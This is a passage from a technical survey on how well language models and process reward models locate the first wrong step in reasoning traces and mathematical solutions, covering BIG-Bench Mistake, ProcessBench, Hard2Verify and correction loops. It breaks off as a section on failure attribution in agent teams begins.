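When ChatGPT failed to correct a wrong answer in the CRITIC experiments, it could have failed either to find the error or to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They asked five models to find the first mistake in a worked solution. Then they told one of the models where its own mistakes were and measured how often it reached the right answer.

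### The traces and their labels

BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset by Tyen and colleagues, contains 2,186 traces in which Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn model works through a task one numbered step at a time. There are five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, keeping track of objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, evaluating arithmetic expressions, and closing a sequence of brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). Tyen and colleagues chose tasks that PaLM 2 did badly on and where people can recognise mistakes without special knowledge.

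For each of the first four tasks, at least three people read each of 300 traces and stopped at the first wrong step. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The annotators of Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions agreed on the exact step far less often. The 986 bracket traces vary little in form, so the researchers labelled them mostly by program.

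In one trace, PaLM 2 sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. In the first two steps, it compares initial letters and puts "credulity" first and "hypochlorite" second, with the two p-words tied. In step 3, it compares the second letters of the tied words. In step 4, it writes the combined order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa" but leaves out "hypochlorite", which is the labelled mistake. In step 5, it lists all four words in the correct order.

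A trace can contain a mistake and still end in a right answer. This was common in the logical deduction task, where 255 of the 300 traces had wrong answers but 294 contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 traces with right answers contained one. A critic that flags such a trace is correct about the reasoning, but the resulting repair can only leave the answer right or make it wrong.

### Finding the first mistake

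The critics had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none, and only an exact match counted. Tyen and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. With the first, the critic saw the whole trace and gave the step number. With the second, it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step in turn, and they took the first "no" as the error's location. The third worked like the second, except that the critic reasoned in writing before each verdict.

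GPT-4 did best, locating the mistake or correctly reporting none in 52.9% of traces when it used yes-or-no checks. It scored 39.8% when it saw the whole trace at once and 43.4% when it reasoned about each step. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.3%, and the other three models stayed below 25%.

The table splits GPT-4's results into traces without a mistake and traces with one. All figures are percentages.

| | Clean traces passed: whole trace | Yes or no per step | Reasoning per step | Mistakes located: whole trace | Yes or no per step | Reasoning per step |
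|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 88.2 | 82.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 | 39.5 | 30.8 |
| Shuffled objects | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 62.7 | 92.3 |
| Logical deduction | 100 | 100 | 0 | 39.5 | 67.0 | 10.5 |
| Arithmetic | 53.2 | 46.8 | 27.4 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| Brackets | 98.4 | 78.6 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 40.8 | 43.9 |

(The logical deduction set has only six clean traces, so its first three figures mean little.)

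Checking step by step found more mistakes on most tasks, but it also raised more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues suggest that if every check has some chance of finding fault, more checks will produce more flags. Suppose a critic wrongly rejects a correct step with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it flags a clean trace of n steps is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

The bracket traces average 24.5 steps, so a critic that wrongly rejected 1% of correct steps would flag about 22% of clean traces. GPT-4 flagged 21% of them when it gave a yes-or-no answer for each step. When it reasoned about each step, it flagged 86%, which would require rejecting about 8% of correct steps. The number of checks can't explain this increase, because GPT-4 still made one check per step. Longer replies may give GPT-4 more opportunities to raise a doubt.

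These false alarms barely affect the overall scores, because only about one in eight of the hand-labelled traces contains no mistake. A critic can also score above zero without locating any mistakes. On word sorting, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 11.3% when it read whole traces, because it passed all 34 traces that had no mistake but located none of the 266 mistakes in the rest.

BIG-Bench Mistake also tests whether flags could serve as a cruder signal that the final answer was wrong. GPT-4's yes-or-no checks had weighted F1 scores between 76 and 86 on the five tasks, compared with 78 for calling every answer wrong.

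### Giving the model the location

To test correction, Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 revise its own traces with a method they call backtracking. PaLM 2 had written them at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next word. If the first mistake was in step 4, for example, the researchers kept steps 1 to 3 and had the model rewrite step 4 at temperature 1, which allows less probable choices. They generated up to eight versions to get one that differed from the original. The model then finished the trace at temperature 0.

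The prompt didn't mention a mistake or explain what had been wrong. In the word-sorting example, it would contain the three correct steps, and PaLM 2 would continue from there.

As a control, the researchers also backtracked to randomly chosen steps. Studies of code repair use a similar control, with random spans of code. The table gives the recovery and damage rates as percentages. An answer counts as correct if its final result is right.

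| | True location: wrong answers fixed | True location: right answers broken | Random location: wrong answers fixed | Random location: right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9 | 6.7 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 11.4 | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 0 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 15.9 |

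The model corrected between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers when given the true location of the mistake as when given a random one. On shuffled objects, random locations still led to nearly half as many corrections as true ones. Some of the random locations must have fallen on or before the first mistake, which also removes the mistake from the part that the model keeps.

Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in self-correction is finding mistakes, and that correction itself is robust. The first claim is better supported. Even when PaLM 2 was given the true location of the mistake, 56% of the wrong answers on shuffled objects stayed wrong, as did 82% on arithmetic and on brackets. Some of these traces may have gone wrong again at a later step, and another round of backtracking could have helped, but the experiment stopped after one. PaLM 2 also never had to understand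 its mistake, because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities that the model needed for its first attempt, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*.

Even when given the true error location, the method could turn a right answer wrong because it also reworked traces that had reached the right answer despite a mistake. If PaLM 2 left out "hypochlorite" and then recovered it by luck, a fresh attempt might not recover it. The damage rates are imprecise, however. The 6.7% on shuffled objects is 3 answers out of 45, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 18%.

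### How accurate the locator has to be

As with the invented critic, whether backtracking raises accuracy depends on how many answers were right at the start. Tyen and colleagues calculate from the rates for shuffled objects that a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%, even though every error location it receives is correct. The break-even starting accuracy is about 87% for shuffled objects and 68% for word sorting.

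The estimated fall from 99% is probably too large, because it applies PaLM 2's rate of turning right answers wrong to a much better model. With true labels, the method changes only traces that contain a mistake, so a right answer is at risk only if its trace contains one. A model that is nearly always right presumably produces fewer such traces.

Real locators are sometimes wrong, so the researchers simulated locators of different quality to see how much accuracy backtracking needs. A locator with 70% accuracy, for example, received the true label 70% of the time and otherwise a false one, drawn at random to match where mistakes occur in the dataset. On most tasks, once accuracy passed about 60–70%, backtracking fixed a larger share of wrong answers than it broke of right ones.

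This figure is not the accuracy at which every correction loop becomes worthwhile, because the two shares have different denominators and cancel out only if half of the first answers are right. The simulation also assumes that a locator's errors are scattered at random, whereas a real one may tend to blame steps that come too late. Exact accuracy is a crude measure, since it counts a guess one step too early as a failure even though that guess would still remove the mistake.

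The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the earlier control, in which using random locations fixed a larger share than it broke on three of the five tasks. The two tests chose their random locations differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

Tyen and colleagues then trained an actual locator, using PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn. They trained it on four tasks and tested it on the fifth. It located between 6% and 38% of mistakes exactly (counting correct reports of no mistake), well short of the threshold. It beat Unicorn on four of the five tasks when Unicorn read whole traces. When Unicorn used its best prompt for each task, it beat the trained classifier on two, including logical deduction, where it scored 38% to the classifier's 6%. The experiment does show that some skill at finding mistakes carries over to a new kind of task.

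### The same test on reasoning models

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave BIG-Bench Mistake to reasoning models. The table shows some of their results as percentages, with GPT-4's best scores from the original study added.

| | Brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Shuffled objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
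| GPT-4, whole trace | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4, best prompt for each task | 44.3 | 67.7 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

OpenAI's o3 averages 84% on this dataset, so the claim that language models can't find reasoning errors no longer holds here. But the progress is smaller than the rerun makes it look, because von Recum and colleagues compare the new models with GPT-4's scores from judging the whole trace at once. GPT-4 had already reached 90.7% on the shuffled-objects task when it reasoned about each step.

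The two versions of Qwen3-30B give some idea of what reasoning training contributes. The reasoning version does far better on word sorting and brackets and clearly better on logical deduction, but the two are almost level on arithmetic and shuffled objects. The ordinary version was already well ahead of GPT-4 on arithmetic, so reasoning training can't fully explain the newer models' lead. Reasoning models also don't all do well, since R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 25% on logical deduction, below GPT-4's whole-trace score.

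Word sorting is the only task on which o3 is still far from perfect. Ambiguous mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason, because the human annotators agreed almost completely on the labels for that task. But the annotators had written guidelines, while the reasoning models had no worked examples showing what counted as a mistake.

The rerun reports a single score per task, which could hide many false alarms. A critic that found every mistake but also flagged every trace without one would still score about 88% on the four hand-labelled tasks. The critics were also reading PaLM 2's work on problems that strong models can now often solve almost perfectly. Having the right answer helps a critic find where another model's solution goes wrong, but a critic reviewing its own failures on hard problems doesn't have that advantage.

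Locating errors is still difficult in other material. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can find the first wrong step in solutions to visual puzzles. GPT-5 found it in 52.6% of cases, and the best model reported, SkyWork-R1V3-38B, in 62.3%. These figures are for direct answers, but reasoning first made little difference. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.0%, ahead of GPT-5, so scores on this task don't simply reflect general ability.

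o3 dates from April 2025, and stronger models have since followed it. Some researchers now use them to produce the labels. For *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked errors at 3,197 positions in failed solutions and wrote a short correction for each. An automatic check made sure that the passage it quoted was really in the solution. This catches invented quotations, but a model can quote a passage accurately and still blame the wrong step.

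### Recovering without a critic

Reasoning models can also detect a mistake while still reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's reasoning short at one of five points, inserted material such as a false step or an invented mathematical fact, and had the model continue eight times from the altered text.

Most models recovered from false steps nearly every time. On logic problems, QwQ-32B still gave the right answer in 99.8% of runs after one false step and in 99.1% after five, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between one false step and the next. The rate for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

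Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning in a more assertive style, expressions of doubt became rarer and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The paraphrases almost always kept the same content, so the style of the reasoning seems to affect whether a model questions it.

These high rates don't show how well a model recovers from its own failures, because the researchers selected problems that the models could solve and the false steps came from a different model. Mistakes near the start did more harm than later ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that errors in the first step can seriously lower the chance of a correct result.

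### Clean and faulty beginnings

Samanta and colleagues studied models that located mistakes in their own failed solutions. Their method, Thought-ICS, has the model write one complete thought at a time and mark where it ends. If a verifier rejects the answer, the model identifies the first wrong thought, the system discards that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from there. This process then repeats. They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

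One example is a physics problem about decaying particles. The model set up the problem wrongly in step 6 but identified step 10 as the error. It rewrote the ending and got the same wrong answer. On the next round, it identified step 6 as the error, returned to step 5, and solved the problem with the exponential decay law.

In the main comparison, models that restarted from an error-free prefix reached the right answer two to four times as often as those whose prefix still contained the error. The difference was only about 5 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that even an error-free prefix led to success in perhaps 7–10% of attempts. Such low rates are less surprising given that the loop keeps retrying the problems it has failed to solve.

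To decide which prefixes were clean, Samanta and colleagues used an "oracle" that was a consensus of three language models (Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini). The three models chose the same step in 51% of cases and came within one step of each other in 74%. When they disagreed, the earliest choice became the reference. If that choice was too early, a prefix could count as faulty when it contained no mistake. The researchers therefore use these labels to compare methods, not to measure absolute accuracy.

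The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference the clean prefix caused. Mistakes in difficult problems are probably harder both to locate and to repair, which would produce a gap even if the prefix had no effect. Tyen and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence on this point because it tried true and random locations on the same traces.

Dividing the reasoning into thoughts seemed to help models locate errors. With that division, about 63% of the prefixes were free of mistakes by the same reference, compared with 42% when models wrote continuous reasoning and had to quote the faulty passage. In the other 58% of those cases, the model pointed too late. The simulated locators assumed that wrong guesses were scattered at random, but these were not, and a late guess always leaves the mistake in place.

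Samanta and colleagues report gains of 20–40% when they use an answer key to tell the model which answers are wrong, but correction accounts for only part of this. On AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b rose from 21% to 61% by writing in separate thoughts, before it corrected anything, and correction raised it to 72%. Length limits may have contributed to the first rise, since ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) while the thought-by-thought version could run much longer. On multiple-choice questions, telling a model that its answer is wrong also helps it guess, as Huang and colleagues found. With the answer key, the smallest Llama model rose from 22% to 63% on the four-option GPQA questions, but only from 5% to 12% on AIME.

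Without the answer key, the models had to judge their own answers, and correction did more harm than good. A single self-check flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of right ones. Correction then fixed 6.2% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of the initially right ones. The researchers also took nine verdicts at a time and sent an answer for repair only if all nine were negative. This cut the rate of falsely triggered repairs to about 5%, but correction still spoiled 6.0% of right answers and fixed only 3.5% of wrong ones.

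A simpler safeguard worked better. The system returns to the first answer when the model rejects its answer but can't find a mistake, or when it runs out of attempts. The damage had been concentrated in those runs. On AIME, unrestricted self-correction lowered gpt-oss-20b's score from 61% to 30%. With the safeguard, it finished at 63%.

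## Finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions

The puzzles in BIG-Bench Mistake were simple enough for people without special training to label. Competition mathematics is harder to check because a wrong step can look plausible even to someone who knows the subject, and a proof often has no final answer to compare with an answer key. Researchers have trained specialised models to score the steps of such solutions and have paid mathematicians to mark the errors a critic should find.

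### Process reward models and prompted critics

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and the solution so far, and gives the latest step a score, usually between 0 and 1. It normally writes no text, so it is fast. A prompted critic is a general language model told to look for the first mistake. It can reason in writing before it answers, which takes longer but lets it redo calculations.

A PRM's score can mean two things. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use it for the probability that the step is correct, but note that others use it for the probability that a solution with this beginning will reach the right final answer. A correct step that is unlikely to lead to the right answer should score high only on the first measure, while an error that the model will probably notice and fix should score high only on the second.

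What a process reward model (PRM) learns to measure depends on its training labels. In the PRM800K dataset, people marked each step as good, neutral or bad. The Math-Shepherd dataset needed no human markers. Instead, a language model finished each solution several times from every step, and the step's label came from how many attempts reached the right answer. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, object that labels made this way measure a step's usefulness and not its correctness.

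The counts are also noisy, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*. If the true chance of success is 50%, the share of successes in 16 attempts has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so one run might record 10 successes and the next only 6. Their model predicts both the chance of success and how reliable that prediction is. This improved the choice among 16 candidate answers by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, but barely changed the detection of wrong steps.

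Pisano and Navigli took step labels from planning puzzles, where a program can work out exactly what each action does. They gave an impossible action a score of 0, an action that makes the goal unreachable 0.25, and an action on a shortest route to the goal 1. This produced about a million labelled steps, and adding them to the usual training data improved process reward models (PRMs) on mathematics and other reasoning.

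A PRM's scores still have to become a location. The usual method is a cutoff: in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, the first step with a score below 0.5 counts as the error, and a solution with no such step counts as correct. Gadetsky and colleagues instead combine the scores into a probability for each possible location. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the probabilities that the steps are correct, then

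P(first error at step j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

and the probability of no error is the product of all the r's. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the first error is at step 3 with probability 0.43, and there is no error with probability 0.29. The cutoff would also name step 3. But suppose a solution has 15 steps that each score 0.95. It then has a 54% chance of containing an error somewhere, although no single step has more than a 5% chance of being the first one. The cutoff passes this solution. A critic in this position has some reason to distrust the solution but no useful place to point to.

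### ProcessBench and its F1 score

In ProcessBench, a model must identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or state that there is none. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K (school problems), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, listed from easiest to hardest. In one problem, the goal is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign before the second cosine, and gets 28 instead of 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the error by testing the identity with θ = 30°.

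The benchmark's F1 score is easy to misread. F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but Zheng and colleagues combine two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic names the exact first error, and b is the share of correct solutions it passes. A critic with a = 60% and b = 90% scores 2 × 60 × 90 / 150 = 72%. If a correction loop tries to repair every flagged solution, it will needlessly try to repair 1 − b, or 10%, of the correct ones.

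A critic with a = 90% and b = 60% also scores 72%, but its false trigger rate is 40%. Out of 900 correct outputs, it would send 360 for repair, while the more cautious critic would send 90. Anyone choosing a critic for a loop therefore needs both accuracies. The table gives them, as percentages, for some of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024 on solutions to OlympiadBench problems.

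| | First error named | Correct solutions passed | False trigger rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 80.2 | 95.6 | 4.4 | 87.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4 | 54.6 | 45.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 92.6 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 58.4 | 41.6 | 51.4 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 35.7 | 87.3 | 12.7 | 50.7 |
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd | 15.0 | 71.1 | 28.9 | 24.8 |

QwQ has a higher F1 than Qwen2.5-72B but raises about six times as many false alarms. Qwen2.5-72B could easily be the better choice in a loop where most solutions are already right. The PRM trained on human labels does far better than the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, though the two probably differ in other ways too.

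ProcessBench counts a solution as correct only if every step is correct. As in BIG-Bench Mistake, some solutions reach the right final answer despite a wrong step. This was true of 52% of the Omni-MATH solutions with the right answer, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K. Flagging these errors improves a critic's score on ProcessBench, but repairing them doesn't help a loop that only needs the final answer.

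More recent papers often give only the F1. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter "decision model", which is a language model with a new output layer that assigns probabilities to the possible answers without writing any text. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 77.2%, compared with 72.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM trained specifically to judge steps. Both scored well below o1-mini, which averaged 87.9% in 2024 by reasoning at length about each solution.

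A PRM with a low ProcessBench score can still be useful for choosing the best of several complete solutions, which is how developers often use PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues had PRMs choose among eight answers to each question. Choosing with the Math-Shepherd PRM, which has an average ProcessBench F1 of 31.5%, gave 60.4% accuracy, and choosing with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave 60.6%. Ranking complete answers evidently takes much less precision than locating an error, so ranking them well is poor evidence that a PRM can find where a repair should start.

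### Harder solutions from stronger models

The solutions in ProcessBench come from older models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems require a proof or a similarly open-ended answer, so a critic can't just compare the result with a memorized answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They rejected any step that was insufficiently justified or relied on an earlier mistake.

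The published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. The table shows critics' scores, in percent, when they were asked directly for the first wrong step.

| | First error named | Correct solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2 | 85.7 | 60.0 |
| o4-mini | 41.8 | 92.9 | 57.6 |
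| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.0 | 55.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.3 | 97.6 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 wrongly flagged 9 of the 42 correct solutions, a false trigger rate of 21%. With so few solutions, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 36%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

Weak critics mostly fail by accepting everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58% on ProcessBench, but here it identified the first error in only 2 of the 158 faulty solutions. Many of the mistakes are gaps in an argument rather than false statements. In one solution, Gemini proved an identity for a single input and then claimed that it held in general. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, acting as critic, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

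Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as worse than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That baseline is too high for this task, because the solutions average about nine steps and a blind guess at the first wrong step would be right only about 11% of the time. The PRM's percentages correspond to 18 correct and 82 faulty solutions, which suggests that it was run on only half of the set.

The critics also judged every step in a single reply, and the researchers derived the first error from these verdicts. GPT-5 flagged 94% of the faulty solutions this way but correctly identified the first wrong step in only about 68%. In more than a quarter of the faulty solutions, it detected an error but picked the wrong step. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 91% and 51%.

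Step-by-step verdicts had raised GPT-4's false alarms on BIG-Bench Mistake. Here they seemed to reduce false alarms for GPT-5, which flagged 6 of the 42 correct solutions instead of 9 and also located more errors. Seed-OSS-36B became more lenient. It passed 98% of correct solutions, up from 88%, but located only 20% of first errors, down from 30%. Developers therefore have to test the prompt with the critic they intend to use.

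Longer reasoning also raised gpt-oss-120b's score for judging individual steps, from 61% at its lowest reasoning setting to 75% at its highest. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference. Voting can cancel out random errors, but it doesn't help if most of the verdicts miss the same gap.

Pandit and colleagues see some reason for optimism in how the three models that wrote the solutions checked their own work. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a weak test, because a critic that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps that were correct, making the two shares equal.

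### Trading misses for false alarms

A critic can find more errors because it has become better at telling right steps from wrong ones, or because it has become more likely to call any step wrong. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed a model's tendency to criticise by intervening on its internals, without retraining it.

The researchers first inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. The models often carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. The researchers recorded the internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) as the models wrote these answers, then subtracted the average activations recorded in runs with clean reasoning. They call the difference a critique vector. Adding it to a model's activations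 pushes the model towards criticism, and subtracting it does the opposite.

On ProcessBench, adding the vector at full strength raised accuracy on faulty solutions by about 5 points in all four models, and subtracting it lowered that accuracy. On BIG-Bench Mistake, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52% to 56%. In one example, a model approved the sum 7 + 2 + 20 = 30 after checking it twice, but with the vector added, it identified the correct total as 29.

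But accuracy on correct solutions sometimes fell, notably for Qwen3-4B. Phan and colleagues suggest that the push makes the model revise its view of a solution even when it is right. They call the drop insignificant because F1 still rose, but a higher F1 isn't enough for a correction loop.

Suppose, with invented figures, that steering raises a critic's accuracy on faulty solutions from 50% to 55% but lowers its accuracy on correct ones from 90% to 86%. Its F1 rises from 64.3% to 67.1%. On 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct, it locates 5 more errors and raises 36 more false alarms. If repair fixes 70% of the newly located errors and breaks 20% of the correct outputs wrongly flagged, as in the earlier invented example, the change fixes 3.5 more outputs but breaks 7.2 more, so the loop does worse despite the critic's higher benchmark score. ProcessBench scores do little to reveal this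 problem because about 65% of the benchmark's solutions are faulty.

A PRM's cutoff involves the same trade-off, since raising it flags more steps, both right and wrong. A cutoff that suits one set of problems may also be wrong for another. This happened when Agnihotri and Kapoor used their decision model to judge a small model's final answers to problems that the small model, Qwen3-1.7B, mostly failed. On average, the judge overestimated the answers' chance of being right, putting it at 28% when 17% were right. Yet it scored 35% of the correct answers below 0.5, so a loop with that cutoff would have sent them for repair. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the judge on problems of mixed difficulty, and they suggest recalibrating it with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

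### Solving again from either side of the flag

Expert labels for steps are expensive, so Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested their critic without them. They took 800 wrong answers that Qwen3-1.7B gave to hard problems and had the critic flag the first wrong step in each. Qwen3-1.7B then continued each solution four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. They graded the attempts with an answer key.

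If the flag is too late, both sets of attempts start from work that already contains the mistake, so they tend to fail. If it is too early, both start from correct work, and including the flagged step should make little difference. Only a flag on a step that damages the solution should produce a large drop in success. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on randomly chosen steps and on steps flagged by a judge that used the same language model but was read in the usual way, from its next-word probabilities.

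| | Success from just before the step | Success from just after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 9.1% | 9.7% | −0.6 points |
| Ordinary judge | 10.6% | 6.1% | 4.4 points |
| Decision model | 13.3% | 6.9% | 6.4 points |

The ordinary judge's drop was calculated from unrounded figures. Including the step that the decision model flagged roughly halved the chance of success, while including a random step made no real difference. On the 668 answers in which both judges flagged a step, the decision model's drop was 1.6 points larger than the ordinary judge's (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.1). So there is strong evidence that the decision model's flags are better than random ones, but fairly weak evidence that they are better than the ordinary judge's.

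The test can't show that the flagged step is false, because a valid step that leads into a dead end also lowers the chance of success. Math-Shepherd's labels have the same ambiguity. The test also doesn't measure what share of flags were exactly right or, because it used only wrong answers, how often the critic would flag a correct solution.

Its great advantage is that it measures whether discarding the flagged step improves the odds of a correct solution, which is what matters for repair. Even so, Qwen3-1.7B failed about 87% of the time when it started from just before the step that the decision model flagged. Some of those partial solutions may still have contained an error, and the rest belonged to problems that Qwen3-1.7B could seldom solve at all.

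### When the reference label is wrong

If a benchmark wrongly labels a solution as correct, a critic's objection to the real mistake counts as a false alarm. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 solutions as correct, but 5 of them contain errors. If a critic flags 4 of those 5 and 5 of the 95 correct ones, its measured false trigger rate is 9%, but its true rate is 5.3%.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such faults can be. Physicists re-examined six physics benchmarks question by question to find out why strong models had lost marks. On three benchmarks with questions from public sources, they audited 152 cases that had been counted as model errors. Only 4 were actual model errors, and the other 148 came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions or bad grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6)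 because the reference had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

The 97% applies only to questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong model, failed on every attempt, and these are more likely than other questions to be faulty. The reviewers discarded 57 of the 300 questions in these three sets as faulty, so 19% is a better guide to the overall error rate. The true rate could be higher, since they didn't audit the questions that the model got right.

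Correcting the faults raised GPT-5.6-Sol's scores considerably. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, its score rose from 47% to 79% after the reviewers cut the set from 202 questions to 116. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, its score rose from 61% to 87% after the reviewers removed one of the 50 questions and repaired 29 others.

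These labels concern final answers, so the 19% cannot be applied to the step labels in ProcessBench or Hard2Verify. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on its label, which should remove many mistakes. But agreement was much harder to reach on difficult work. Among the solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three annotators all agreed on 96% of the correct GSM8K ones and 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on olympiad-level problems.

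Training labels have the same weakness. Pisano and Navigli note that PRM800K's annotators had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time, and conclude that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong. The 25% figure is closer to a worst case than an estimate, because many annotators presumably exceeded the minimum.

Experts can check a critic's record by rereading the solutions where it disagrees with the label. They need to reread apparent misses as well as apparent false alarms, since the critic may be right to accept a step that an annotator wrongly rejected. They will still miss cases where the critic and the label are wrong in the same way.

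### What a proof checker can locate

A formal proof checker such as Lean removes most disputes over whether a step follows. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts a line only if fixed rules justify it. When a line fails, the checker gives its exact position and usually shows what remains to be proved. It needs no cutoff, and it won't accept an invalid proof unless the program has a bug.

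The checker can, however, reject a sound idea that is written badly or incompletely. The line it rejects may also come after the real mistake. In a proof by induction, for example, an author may start with a claim that is too weak. Every line passes until the last case, which can't be proved from that claim. The checker correctly rejects the last case, but the author needs to fix the claim at the start.

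A checker also doesn't establish whether the theorem it has verified is the one the author intended. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a theorem that uses subtraction may not mean what a mathematician would assume. The assumptions in a formal statement can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows and the proof is valid but worthless. A person or a language-model critic still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, although the statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

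## Finding the step that made an agent fail

In failure attribution, a critic reads the trace of a failed agent run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the step that made the run fail. The trace mixes plans, web pages, program output and messages between agents, and it lacks the fixed rules about what may follow from what that let a proof checker reject a particular line. Often the only certain fact is that the final result was wrong, and the critic has to work back from there.

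Most of this research is about teams of agents, in which several language models have separate roles, such as planning, searching the web or writing code. Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, because a team has only a few agents and each may act many times. A critic that picks the wrong step may still pick the right agent.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

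Who&When, the benchmark that introduced the task in 2025, defines the decisive step through an imagined correction. Suppose the agent had acted correctly at step t and the run had continued from there. If the run would then have succeeded, t is a candidate, and the earliest candidate is the decisive step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, write this as a formula that amounts to

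decisive step = min { t : correcting step t turns failure into success }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest point after which success was impossible:

decisive step = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

The two can disagree about a very short trace. In an invented example, a team of agents has to email a client the company's revenue for 2025.

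1. The planner asks for the figure, a check and an email.
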